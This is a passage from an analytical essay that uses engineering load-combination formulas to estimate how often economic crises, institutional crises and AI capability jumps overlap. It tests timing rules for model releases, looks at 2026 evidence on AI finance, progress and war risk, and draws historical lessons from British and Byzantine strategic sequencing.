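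Let r be the average number of times a year that a stress starts, and d the number of years it lasts. Stress 1 is then under way for a fraction r₁d₁ of the time. Stress 2 starts r₂ times a year, so it starts during stress 1 at a rate of r₂ × r₁d₁. The overlap can also begin the other way round, when stress 1 starts during stress 2, at a rate of r₁ × r₂d₂. Adding the two gives the rate at which overlaps begin:

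r₁r₂(d₁ + d₂).

With three stresses, a triple overlap begins when the last one starts while the other two are under way. If stress 3 is the last, this happens at a rate of r₃ × r₁d₁ × r₂d₂. Any of the three could be the last, so the total is

r₁r₂r₃(d₁d₂ + d₁d₃ + d₂d₃).

Both formulas assume that the stresses are independent and that each is rare. The table applies them to three stresses with invented figures.

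| Stress | Starts per year (r) | Duration in years (d) | Share of time under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic crisis | 0.05 | 2 | 10 percent |
| Institutional crisis | 0.05 | 4 | 20 percent |
| Capability jump | 0.25 | 0.5 | 12.5 percent |

The three rates multiply to 0.000625, and the sum in brackets is 8 + 1 + 2 = 11. Triple overlaps therefore begin at a rate of 0.006875 a year, or about once in 145 years. The chance of at least one triple overlap in ten years is 1 − e^(−0.06875), which is 6.6 percent. Overlaps of just two stresses are much more common. An institutional crisis and a capability jump overlap about once in 18 years, an economic crisis and a jump about once in 32 years, and the two crises about once in 67 years.

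All three stresses are under way together 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.125, or 0.25 percent, of the time. Dividing that fraction by the rate at which triple overlaps begin gives their average length, 0.36 years, or a little over four months.

These stresses are not very rare by engineering standards. According to Wen and Pearce, most short-lived loads on structures are present less than 1.5 percent of the time, whereas the institutional crisis here is present 20 percent of the time. *Upcrossing Rate Solution for Load Combinations* (1979) compared Wen's approximation with an exact solution for two loads and found it accurate over a broad range, even though it assumes very infrequent loads. But because crises take up so much of the time here, the result depends on how their rate is defined. If 0.05 is the number of crises per year averaged over all years, the calculated rate of triple overlaps holds. If it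 is the number per year of calm, with no new crisis of the same kind until the old one ends, the rate of triple overlaps falls to 0.0046 and the ten-year chance falls from 6.6 to 4.5 percent. The 6.6 percent figure is therefore a rough estimate.

### Two timing rules

Suppose a government could stop a capability jump from starting at certain times, for instance by having companies hold back their most capable models. Under Rule A, no jump may start while both an economic crisis and an institutional crisis are under way. Under the stricter Rule B, no jump may start while either is under way.

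Which overlaps each rule prevents depends on the order in which the stresses start. Three stresses can start in six orders, and if their durations are fixed, one can calculate how often each order leads to a triple overlap.

| Order of starting | Triple overlaps in 10,000 years | Rule A prevents it? | Rule B prevents it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional, economic, jump | 37.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Economic, institutional, jump | 12.5 | Yes | Yes |
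| Institutional, jump, economic | 11.7 | No | Yes |
| Economic, jump, institutional | 5.5 | No | Yes |
| Jump, institutional, economic | 0.8 | No | No |
| Jump, economic, institutional | 0.8 | No | No |

Rule A prevents the triple overlaps in which the jump comes last, nearly three-quarters of the total. It lowers the ten-year chance of one from 6.6 percent to 1.9 percent. It delays only about 2 percent of jumps, because both crises are under way at once for that share of the time (0.1 × 0.2). Rule B prevents every triple overlap except those in which the jump comes first, and lowers the chance to about 0.16 percent. But it delays about 28 percent of jumps, because at least one crisis is under way for that share of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.8).

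Rule B's delays are also longer, which widens the difference between the rules. A jump that Rule A holds back waits about ten months on average for one of the crises to end. Under Rule B, it waits about 21 months for both to end, and longer if a new crisis begins in the meantime. With 2.5 jumps expected in a decade, Rule A adds about 15 days of delay per decade and Rule B more than 14 months. Rule A removes 4.8 percentage points of risk, and the extra 14 months of delay under Rule B remove another 1.7.

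Rule A does so well because the jump is shorter than the two crises and so comes last in most triple overlaps. If safeguards took two years to catch up instead of six months, the jump would last as long as the economic crisis. The jump would then come last in only about 40 percent of triple overlaps, and Rule A would prevent only those.

These calculations ignore that a delayed jump still starts later. Under Rule A, it starts as soon as one crisis ends. The other is usually still going on, and another crisis of the kind that just ended could begin during the next six months. Allowing for this raises the ten-year chance only from 1.9 to about 2.0 percent. The correction would be larger if several companies were waiting and all released their models at once.

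Rule A also does nothing to prevent just two stresses from overlapping. If a jump and an economic crisis together are enough to exceed coping capacity, the government needs Rule B, which cuts overlaps between those two by 80 percent. In the remaining 20 percent, the economic crisis begins during the jump, and no rule about jumps can prevent that.

An overlap only sometimes causes a breakdown. In Wen's method, the engineer multiplies the rate of each kind of event by the chance that it makes the structure fail, then adds up the results. Suppose a triple overlap has a 30 percent chance of causing a lasting breakdown, a jump has a 1 percent chance whatever else is happening, and nothing else is dangerous. The chance of breakdown in ten years is then 4.5 percent with no rule, 3.0 percent with Rule A and 2.5 percent with Rule B. More than half the original risk comes from the jumps themselves,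 and neither rule reduces that part.

The planner can also change the other quantities in the formula. If institutional crises lasted two years instead of four, the ten-year chance of a triple overlap would fall from 6.6 to 3.7 percent without delaying any jump. A country might shorten its crises with faster courts or clearer rules of succession, which would also be useful in ordinary times.

### Adding a common cause

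All this assumes that the stresses are independent. In the summer of 2010, an area of high pressure over Russia brought drought and fires there and blocked an area of low pressure over Pakistan, which then had its worst floods for centuries. *Concurrent hot and dry summers more common in future* (2017), a press release from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, says that Russia stopped exporting wheat to Egypt after the Russian harvest failed, and that the higher prices contributed to political instability in Egypt. Multiplying the separate rates of Russian droughts, Pakistani floods and Egyptian unrest would have made this combination look almost impossible.

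Now suppose that in the invented example a common cause, such as a major war, starts all three stresses at once on average once a century. This adds 0.01 to the yearly rate of triple overlaps, raising it from 0.006875 to 0.016875. The chance of at least one triple overlap in ten years becomes 15.5 percent.

| | No rule | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent stresses | 6.6 percent | 1.9 percent | 0.16 percent |
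| With a common cause that starts all three at once | 15.5 percent | 11.2 percent | 9.7 percent |

The rules still prevent nearly as many chance overlaps as before. Rule A removes 4.3 percentage points instead of 4.8. But they don't prevent overlaps produced by the common cause, because neither crisis is under way when the jump starts, so the government has no signal to delay it. Rule B, which had almost eliminated triple overlaps, now leaves well over half the risk.

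Dependence between stresses has the largest effect on how often they overlap, because one event can cause all of them. The rate of these overlaps is the rate of that event. A chance overlap needs three separate events to fall close together, so its rate is a product that includes three small numbers. A common cause that occurs only once a century can therefore produce more overlaps than chance does.

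A common cause raises the rate of overlap far more when the stresses are short. Wen and Pearce considered loads that last about 50 minutes and follow a common event, such as a storm, after an average of about eight hours. The common event happens once a year and always produces every load. Treating the loads as independent would give a rate of 0.0002 coincidences a year for two loads, but the true rate is 0.1, which is 500 times higher. For three loads, the true rate is about 330,000 times higher. In the invented example, the common cause multiplies the rate by only about 2.5, because crises that last for years overlap fairly often by chance anyway.

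Wen and Pearce's model also shows when a timing rule could help despite a common cause, since one cause can start several stresses at different times. When they made one load's delay after the storm about twice as long as the other's, and made both delays less variable, the rate of coincidence fell from 0.1 to 0.039.

Suppose the war starts all three stresses within a few weeks of each other, in random order. Rule A can stop the jump if it comes last, which happens a third of the time. Rule B can stop it if it comes second or last, which happens two-thirds of the time. The ten-year chance falls to 8.2 percent under Rule A and 3.4 percent under Rule B, compared with 11.2 and 9.7 percent when all three start at once. For this to work, the government would have to recognise a crisis within days and have control over the jump, which it would not have if the war led someone to steal a model and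 publish it.

Making the common cause less likely may be a better use of effort. Diplomacy that made the war half as likely would lower the yearly rate of triple overlaps by 0.005, as much as Rule A does, and would also prevent some wars.

The result depends on how reliably the common cause starts each stress. If it starts each one only half the time, and independently, all three follow in one case in eight, and the ten-year chance is about 8 percent rather than 15.5. The result also depends on whether the common cause adds new crises or explains some already counted. If one in five economic crises, one in five institutional crises and one in 25 jumps already came from the war, the independent rates would be lower and the ten-year chance would be 13.3 percent.

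Historical data may not help much in choosing between these figures. A cause that operates once a century has a 61 percent chance of not appearing in 50 years of data. A planner would then most likely see no sign of it, assume the stresses were independent, and report a risk of 6.6 percent when the true figure was 15.5 percent.

### When only the extremes go together

A common cause may link two stresses only when both are extreme. For example, the worst depressions and the worst constitutional crises might tend to arrive together even if mild recessions and minor political disputes were unrelated. Statisticians call this *tail dependence*, after the tails of a distribution, where the extreme values are. To measure it, they take the cases in which one quantity is extreme and calculate the share in which the other is equally extreme, then repeat this with stricter thresholds. There is tail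 dependence if the share settles above zero instead of falling towards it.

An ordinary correlation is not enough to determine how often extreme stresses overlap. Suppose two quantities follow the normal distribution (the bell curve) and have a correlation of 0.5. When one reaches a level expected one year in ten, the other is equally extreme 32 percent of the time. That share falls to 13 percent for levels expected one year in a hundred, and to 5 percent for one year in a thousand.

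The Student-t distribution, a similar curve with fatter tails, can have the same correlation but behave quite differently. With four degrees of freedom (which control how fat the tails are), the share is 29 percent at one year in a hundred and 26 percent at one in a thousand, and it never falls below 25 percent. Someone who knew only the correlation and assumed a bell curve would underestimate how often the rarest coincidences occur by a factor of five. *Exposure of trees to drought-induced die-off* compares versions of these two models for drought and heat because trees might face severe water shortage and severe heat together more often than the bell curve implies.

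Hot, dry summers are a well-measured case of dependence. Zscheischler and Seneviratne (2017), in *Dependence of drivers affects risks associated with compound events*, found that heat and drought coincide much more often than they would if they were independent. They coincide two to four times as often, according to the ETH Zurich release, and up to five times as often in the American Midwest. If a very hot summer and a very dry one each come one year in ten, and the two are independent, they would coincide once a century. At two to four times that rate, they would coincide once every 25 to 50 years.

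This is strong evidence of dependence but not, by itself, of tail dependence. A factor of two to four means that 20 to 40 percent of very hot summers are also very dry, and the bell curve with a correlation of 0.5 gives 32 percent. Distinguishing tail dependence from the bell curve's ordinary correlation would require data on much rarer summers, for which there are few records.

Harvests give a more direct example of a common cause making stresses coincide. A few regions grow most of the world's staple crops, and good harvests in some usually make up for bad ones in others. In *Risks of synchronized low yields are underestimated*, Kornhuber, Lesk and colleagues (2023) studied large, stationary waves in the jet stream, the band of fast winds high above the middle latitudes. These waves can bring heat or rain to several regions at once. Between 1960 and 2014, 20 years had no wave of one particular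 kind, and combined wheat and maize yields were below trend in both North America and western Europe in 5 of them (25 percent). In the 15 years with more than one such wave, this happened 6 times (40 percent), or 1.6 times as often.

A region's yield is below trend in roughly half of all years, so two independent regions would both be below trend about 25 percent of the time, which matches the years without waves. Separating the years by the suspected cause makes the link visible. An analyst who pooled all 35 years would find both regions below trend 31 percent of the time and might think the link too slight to matter. The numbers are small, however, and one different harvest would have changed the ratio noticeably. A yield slightly below trend is also much less severe than a failed harvest, so the figure of 1.6 may not hold for the years that would cause a famine.

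Computer models did not solve this problem. Kornhuber and colleagues found that climate models reproduced the waves well but mostly underestimated the accompanying heat and changes in rainfall. For the same kind of wave, crop models that used this simulated weather showed almost no average loss across the regions, while real yields fell by about 3 percent. A model can therefore represent a common cause correctly and still underestimate the harm that cause does in several places at once.

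The chance that stresses coincide can also change over time. The review *Weather Extremes Shock Maize Production* reports that, in research using data from 1961 to 2016, the yearly chance of climate risks striking all the main maize regions together rose from 0.8 to 1.1 percent. A planner who averaged over the whole period would understate the current risk.

Records of economic and institutional crises are even thinner. Suppose a country has 50 years of data, and a planner picks the five worst years for the economy and the five worst for its institutions. If the two are independent, there is a 58 percent chance that no year is on both lists. If each of the worst economic years has a 25 percent chance of also being one of the worst institutional years, the chance of no match is about 24 percent. Finding no match would therefore be only weak evidence of independence. Pooling data from many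 countries would add less than it seems to, because countries share financial crises and wars.

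## Checking whether the stresses are independent in 2026

The overlap calculations treated an economic crisis, an institutional crisis and a capability jump as independent, apart from a hypothetical war that started all three. Evidence from late 2026 makes it possible to check some of the real links between pairs of stresses. The check should include international conflict, which can start or worsen each of the others. For each pair, a planner needs to know which stress affects the other, how quickly, and whether it makes the other more or less likely. Some links make stresses less likely to coincide. For example, a financial crash that halted AI research would postpone the next capability jump without a government having to arrange the delay.

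### How AI became part of the economic risk

The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns of a growing risk that several weak points in the financial system will fail together. It cites a continuing conflict in the Middle East, worries about government debt, and repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn. Sky News' *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Bank's earlier warning, in July, that the chance of vulnerabilities "crystallising at the same time" had increased.

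AI is linked to the other stresses mainly through borrowing. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the hyperscalers, the technology firms that run the largest data centres, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is over twice as much as the year before and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank also estimates that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. Many of those commitments are leases and guarantees that support separate companies, so lenders find it hard to tell who would owe what in a crisis.

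An AI bust could spread to other markets in a few steps. Investors decide that AI will earn less than they had hoped, and AI shares fall. Investment funds that bought shares with borrowed money have to raise cash by selling other assets, including government bonds. Governments then pay more to borrow, and the banks that lent to the funds may take losses. There was a mild test of this chain in November, when companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week. Some hedge funds made the fall worse by cutting their borrowing, but prices partly recovered and the damage to other markets was limited. This is reassuring about short falls, though a bust that lasted a year would be a much harder test.

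For now, AI investment is supporting the economy. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey credits it with helping Britain's economy do better than expected. But this makes the economy dependent on spending that is keeping a recession away, and losing that spending would deepen one. The boom may also be raising interest rates for everyone else by adding to the demand for capital.

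A capability jump could cause economic stress more directly, through cyberattacks. The Bank reports that more sophisticated AI agents and freely downloadable models have made such attacks a more prominent threat to financial stability. Banks increasingly rely on the same technologies and suppliers, so a single flaw could disrupt many of them at once.

The evidence for the other direct route, mass unemployment, is much weaker. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees. Firms may still hire fewer juniors even if models cannot do a whole job, so the test does not rule out losses at the start of people's careers. But Bailey sees AI investment helping business services in particular, a sector full of the office work that AI might replace. The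 Bank also considers British households resilient overall, and it attributes the pressure on weaker ones to interest rates and living costs. Job losses could still come to link AI capability strongly to the economy, but planners have little basis for saying when.

### Whether a bust would slow AI

The argument is that a bust would slow AI by reducing its funding. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that spending on AI infrastructure will total $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028, with $1.5 trillion of it from outside investors and lenders. If they all withdrew, about half the planned spending would lose its funding.

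The counterargument is that AI depends less on spending than the sums suggest. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress (better methods, as opposed to more computing power) had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, quotes his colleague Sam McCandlish, who said that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders had mostly guessed higher. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

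One can estimate how much a loss of computing power would matter. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. If a bust divided the compute available for training by k, better methods would make up the loss in

ln k ÷ ln 6 years.

Halving compute would cause a delay of 0.39 years, or less than five months. Even a tenfold cut would cause a delay of only about 15 months. A bust would probably cut compute by less than half, because the chips already in data centres would keep running whoever owned them.

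This estimate assumes that researchers would keep finding better methods at the same rate. They probably would not, because the experiments they rely on also take compute, which Kaplan himself calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some methods also work well only in large training runs, so they would contribute less if runs stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers, in which one technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

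*My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress to algorithms. If a bust stopped the growth of training compute and had no other effect, AI progress would continue at 60 to 80 percent of its previous pace. If the bust also halved the rate at which researchers found new methods, progress would continue at 30 to 40 percent of that pace. So a bust would probably slow AI progress considerably without stopping it.

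Whether the two stresses coincide also depends on what causes the bust. If investors leave because new models have stopped improving, a capability jump during the crisis is unlikely. A bust caused by high interest rates would be unrelated to what the models can do, so research would slow only as money ran short. The worst case is a bust that starts because AI needs much less computing power than lenders assumed. Data centres would then lose value just as capable models became cheaper to build, and the economic crisis and the capability jump would arrive together. Kaplan's and McCandlish's figures make this case more plausible, although cheaper AI might also attract enough new users to keep the data centres full.

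In the earlier invented example, an economic crisis and a capability jump overlapped about once in 32 years. If jumps started 40 percent less often during economic crises, the two would overlap once in 47 years. But if one jump in ten also set off an economic crisis, they would overlap once in 22 years, so the small chance of AI starting a crisis would outweigh the substantial tendency of crises to slow AI.

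### Jumps or steady growth

A timing rule also needs a date to avoid. The best record of the pace of AI progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had been improving by 6 points a year. If a bust cut AI progress to 30 to 40 percent of its present pace, the index would rise by 4 to 6 points a year, about as fast as before reasoning models or a little slower.

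Thirteen models set a record between 12 September 2024 and 9 June 2026. On average, a new record came every 53 days and beat the previous one by about 2 points, with gains ranging from 0.3 to 6 points. At this rate, a government that held back new models during a six-month crisis would face three or four postponed records when the crisis ended. If companies had kept improving their models during the crisis, it would instead face a single jump of about 7 points.

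Claude Fable 5.2 is a possible exception. It scored 174 on its release in November 2026, when the trend line was at 168, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. However, individual models scatter around the line, and the score was just within Epoch's 90 percent range for that week, 164.5 to 174.1. Scores also change over time. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch later put it at 169.

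Others see a real acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of a faster trend in three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR then investigated how much AI is speeding up research inside one company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration is probably due to AI doing AI research.

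Anthropic's rate of progress can have doubled while the industry's stayed constant. Anthropic's best models improved by about 13 points a year on Epoch's scores from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Other companies held the top score in September 2025, but Anthropic held it by June. Some of its acceleration was therefore catching up, which does not move the industry's frontier. Now that Anthropic leads, any further acceleration there will also speed up the frontier.

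Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on how it is measured. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. A 2-point gain on an index can add far more risk than a 5-point gain, which may add almost none. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the attack in 12 percent of attempts, and one that gets each step right 97 percent of the time completes it in 54 percent. Defenders would see steady improvement in each step as a sudden new threat.

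*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Claude Mythos Preview, which alarmed many people with its hacking skills, was a jump. It estimates that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months with that model. Specific abilities can also move differently from the general index. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, behind an Anthropic model at 167. A planner trying to identify a date to avoid should therefore follow particular dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws, because the general index shows only a gradual rise.

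### Institutions that have to keep up

If progress speeds up much further, the number of stresses may matter more than their dates. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to do research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. The resulting "grand challenges", such as new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracy, would arrive in quick succession. They also argue that people cannot always leave these problems to later AI systems, because some decisions will come early and be hard to reverse.

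The overlap formula shows why compression is dangerous even if no individual challenge gets worse. If two kinds of challenge each arise five times a century and take three months to handle, about one century in eight would contain an overlap. If the same challenges arrived within ten years and legislatures still needed three months for each, that decade would contain 1.25 overlaps on average, ten times as many as the century. Faster institutions would help, since overlaps fall in proportion to the time each challenge takes. As with Hobbhahn's five dangers, a planner could spread the challenges out again only by slowing AI itself.

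Oversight already shows signs of falling behind. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. When METR assessed Anthropic, it could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. A government without access to that evidence would have to take a good deal on trust.

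McCandlish acknowledges that a legal threshold covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would miss some capable ones. He says this is why an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, fell outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold ten times lower for large developers.

People can disagree about whether a company has met even its own threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is met when AI at least doubles the pace of progress from what it was before AI contributed much to research. In early November the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it. If a timing rule depends on someone declaring that a jump has begun, a disagreement like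 this could use up much of the time the rule was meant to provide.

The ability of outsiders to see and measure AI is only one part of what an institution needs. Institutions also need public trust, and it is less clear how much AI progress itself erodes that trust, or how soon. Bailey lists weaker public trust among the things that could turn AI investment into a risk to financial stability, so a loss of trust might start an economic stress as well as an institutional one.

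The link between institutions and the economy is easier to observe, and much of it has nothing to do with AI. Government debt has kept rising relative to national income, and the Bank of England thinks this reduces governments' capacity to respond to future shocks. In the load model, that lowers C for every later stress. Political stress can also cause financial stress, as it quickly did in France. Fiscal and political uncertainty pushed up the government's borrowing costs, and hedge funds probably added to the rise by selling, although little of the stress spread to other countries' bonds.

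AI also has some influence on this pair. If AI investment raises interest rates, heavily indebted governments have less money for other things, and an AI bust could spread to their bonds through the funds described earlier. AI could therefore contribute to a finance ministry being short of money when it needs to respond to a capability jump.

### War as a cause and as a consequence

The conflict in the Middle East quickly affected the economy by disrupting energy supplies. Higher energy prices added to inflation and helped to raise interest rates. Higher rates make both AI data centres and government debt more expensive to finance, so the war is a common cause of economic and institutional strain in 2026. The Bank does not describe AI as playing any part in the conflict itself, and if the war affects the chance of a capability jump at all, it makes one less likely.

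The argument that AI affects war is theoretical. It starts from a puzzle that the political scientist James Fearon set out. War destroys things both sides value, so there should always be some peaceful settlement that both would prefer to fighting. One of his explanations for why states fight anyway is the *commitment problem*, in which such a settlement exists but one side cannot be trusted to keep to it later.

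Suppose two rivals are dividing something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 20 by fighting, whatever the outcome. Fighting is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each, and any split that gives both more than 30 is better than war. One rival, the leader, is about to make a breakthrough in AI that will cut the other's chance of winning to 25 percent. After that, fighting will be worth only 5 to the weaker rival, and the leader will be able to push that rival's share down to nearly 5. The leader may promise to be generous, but nobody can hold it to the promise. The weaker rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight now, while fighting is still worth 30.

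The leader could instead compensate the rival in advance, but whether it can pay enough depends on the speed of the shift. A slow shift that cut the rival's prospects by 5 each year would require a payment of about 5 a year, while the sudden shift requires 25 immediately. If the leader can hand over at most 10 at one time, the two sides can reach settlements throughout the slow shift but not the sudden one. States now keep many promises because they expect to deal with each other again and could retaliate. Rapid AI progress could remove this incentive if one state got so far ahead that others could no longer retaliate. The same applies to any technology that could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival used them.

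This resembles German fears about Russia's railways before 1914. In both cases, war comes before the change that states fear, so a capability jump can cause a conflict without overlapping with it. A state might attack because of a forecast, even a mistaken one. Fast progress would make mistakes more likely because states would have more secrets about their own technology and leaders would have less time to understand what each new system could do.

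There are several replies to the argument that AI raises the risk of war. The benefits of AI may be so large that some division of them would leave every state better off than a war, if negotiators could find it in time. AI tools might help them find it or check that others were keeping an agreement. Disruption could also make war less likely as easily as more likely, but that uncertainty can itself raise the expected risk. If the yearly chance of a major war is 1 percent, and AI is equally likely to divide it by ten or multiply it by ten, the expected chance rises to about 5 percent. The argument deserves weight because the mechanism is clear and the stakes are very high, but no state has yet gone to war over a rival's progress in AI.

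### Which stresses can a planner treat as separate?

The table lists the links in both directions. The delays are rough judgements, based on how quickly markets, laws and construction projects usually move.

| Link | How it works | Likely delay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to economy | Expectations about AI drive share prices and borrowing | Days to months | Strong for market swings, untested in a long bust |
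| Capability to economy, through jobs | AI replaces workers faster than they find new jobs | Months to years | Weak |
| Economy to capability | A bust cuts spending on chips and experiments | A year or more | Moderate that AI would slow, weak on how much |
| Capability to institutions | Rules and tests fall behind the models | Months to years | Moderate |
| Institutions to capability | A distracted government neglects safeguards | Months | Weak |
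| Economy to institutions | Debt and interest costs leave governments less to spend | Years | Moderate |
| Institutions to economy | Political uncertainty raises borrowing costs | Days to weeks | Strong for France |
| Conflict to economy | Energy prices and interest rates rise | Days to months | Strong |
| Economy to conflict | Hardship makes fighting more attractive | Unknown | Mixed for civil wars, weak for wars between states |
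| Capability to conflict | A state attacks before its rival gets too far ahead | The war may come first | Theoretical |
| Conflict to capability | Costlier finance slows AI, while military demand may speed it up | Months to years | Weak, with unclear direction |
| Conflict to institutions | War takes up money and leaders' attention | Weeks to years | Moderate, mostly historical |
| Institutions to conflict | A divided government may fail to restrain those who want war | Weeks | Moderate, from cases such as 1914 |

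No two stresses are completely independent, but a planner can treat some pairs as separate over a few months. The best candidate is a capability jump and a political crisis that follows its own schedule, such as a disputed election. AI may weaken institutions over several years, but it does not determine when a court settles the result. There is also little reason to expect a capability jump and a war over energy or territory to start together, unless the war is also about AI.

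The economy and capability are the clearest example of two stresses with AI as a common cause. Technical progress drives both the models and investors' expectations about AI, which now affect share prices, corporate debt and interest rates. A rule about release dates would not reliably separate them, because the market can react to a forecast or a rumour long before a release. Capability and institutions share the same cause over longer periods. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about the pace of progress, that link will become stronger and the political calendar will be a less useful guide.

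The largest unknowns are how much a bust would slow AI and whether AI progress makes war more likely. If a bust slowed AI sharply, it would have part of the effect that a timing rule is meant to have. But if fear of a rival's lead could start a war, a government that spaced out its own releases might still provoke one, because the rival would be responding to the progress it expected. A planner should therefore calculate the benefit of any rule twice, once assuming each of these links is absent and once assuming it is as strong as the evidence allows, and be wary of a rule that is worthwhile in only one of the two cases.

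## What past attempts to keep stresses apart achieved

A timing rule that seems worthwhile still needs someone who can carry it out. Diplomats, grid operators and health officials have all tried to change when stresses occur, and their records show what doing so requires.

### Settling one rivalry to face another

In diplomacy, a state can settle or postpone its quarrel with one rival so that it can concentrate on another. A. Wess Mitchell, a former US assistant secretary of state, calls this *strategic sequencing*. *Strategic Sequencing* (Mitchell 2020), a study written for the Pentagon, examines how Byzantium, Venice, Habsburg Austria and Britain tried to avoid fighting several great powers at once.

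Since 1889, Britain had kept a fleet as large as the next two largest combined. By 1901 the navies of France, Russia, Germany, the United States and Japan were all growing. The Boer War, against Dutch-speaking farmers in South Africa, took 400,000 British troops and quadrupled military spending. If another power had attacked in those years, much of the army would have been nearly 6,000 miles from home. Army planners also wanted 150,000 to 500,000 men to defend India against Russia, though Britain had never kept more than 70,000 there. George Clarke, a civilian analyst, calculated that their plans for Afghanistan would require more than 234,000 camels.

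Lord Selborne, who ran the navy, decided that Britain could not afford to outbuild everyone. He and the foreign secretary, Lord Lansdowne, set out to reduce the number of possible enemies, and a later government completed this effort.

| Year | Settlement with | What Britain conceded | What Britain gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901 | United States | Naval dominance in the Western Hemisphere | One navy fewer to match |
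| 1902 | Japan | First place among the navies in Asia | An ally against Russia |
| 1904 | France | Its claims in Morocco and some African territory | A free hand in Egypt |
| 1907 | Russia | Its ambitions in Tibet and much of Persia | Less danger to India |

By 1904 the British navy had closed its South Atlantic and China stations, which let it bring five battleships and four cruiser squadrons home. When war came in 1914, Britain faced one main enemy, with France, Russia and Japan on its side.

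British leaders had unusually good warning. The German parliament had passed two navy bills in quick succession, and the programme openly named the Royal Navy as the main threat. But British leaders could not settle a rivalry by themselves, because the rival had to agree. Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, approached Germany three times between 1898 and 1901, and Germany turned him down because it expected better terms later. Russia, which also feared Germany, came to terms with Britain only after Japan had defeated it. Mitchell concludes that such settlements need an enemy whom both sides fear more than each other.

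He judges the policy a success, and by Britain's own aims it was. But several of the rivalries came back. Russia's new Bolshevik government resumed the contest in Central Asia and the Middle East after the war. The alliance with Japan lasted two decades, and by the 1930s Britain faced Japan, Germany and Italy at the same time. Neville Chamberlain also tried to deal with those three one at a time, but he had neither the allies nor the fleet to do it.

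Mitchell argues that the settlements also left Austria-Hungary dependent on Germany and turned Russia's attention to the Balkans, which helped create the conditions for the war of 1914. Britain may have made it less likely that it would fight several wars at once while making the largest one more likely. That counts against the policy if it is judged by the risk to Europe as a whole.

### Justinian's empty frontier

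A sixth-century failure shows how a postponed stress can return early. In 532 the Byzantine emperor Justinian paid Persia 11,000 pounds of gold for a "Perpetual Peace" so he could reconquer Africa and Italy. He sent most of his eastern and Balkan troops west, and he stopped paying the garrisons that stayed behind because he needed the money for the tribute.

The peace lasted eight years. In 540 the Persian king, Khusrau, overran the weakened garrisons and sacked many of the empire's largest eastern cities. The client state of Lazica joined the Persian side, an army of Bulgars reached the outer walls of Constantinople, and the Ostrogoths, whom Justinian had only just subdued, rose up in the west. The bare frontiers were a common cause that encouraged several enemies to attack at once, so Justinian's attempt to keep wars apart helped bring them together.

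Mitchell contrasts this with Theodosius II, who faced both Persia and Attila's Huns in 441. Theodosius bought off Attila and made peace with Persia, but he kept a large garrison in the east, and the peace with Persia held for sixty years. Mitchell concludes that a state must keep defending the frontier where it has postponed a war. This is plausible, but the two cases also differ in another way. The White Huns were attacking Persia when it made peace with Theodosius, but were no longer a threat by the time it broke the peace with Justinian. Two cases are too few to show how much the garrison mattered and how much the White Huns did.

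### The simultaneity problem in 2026

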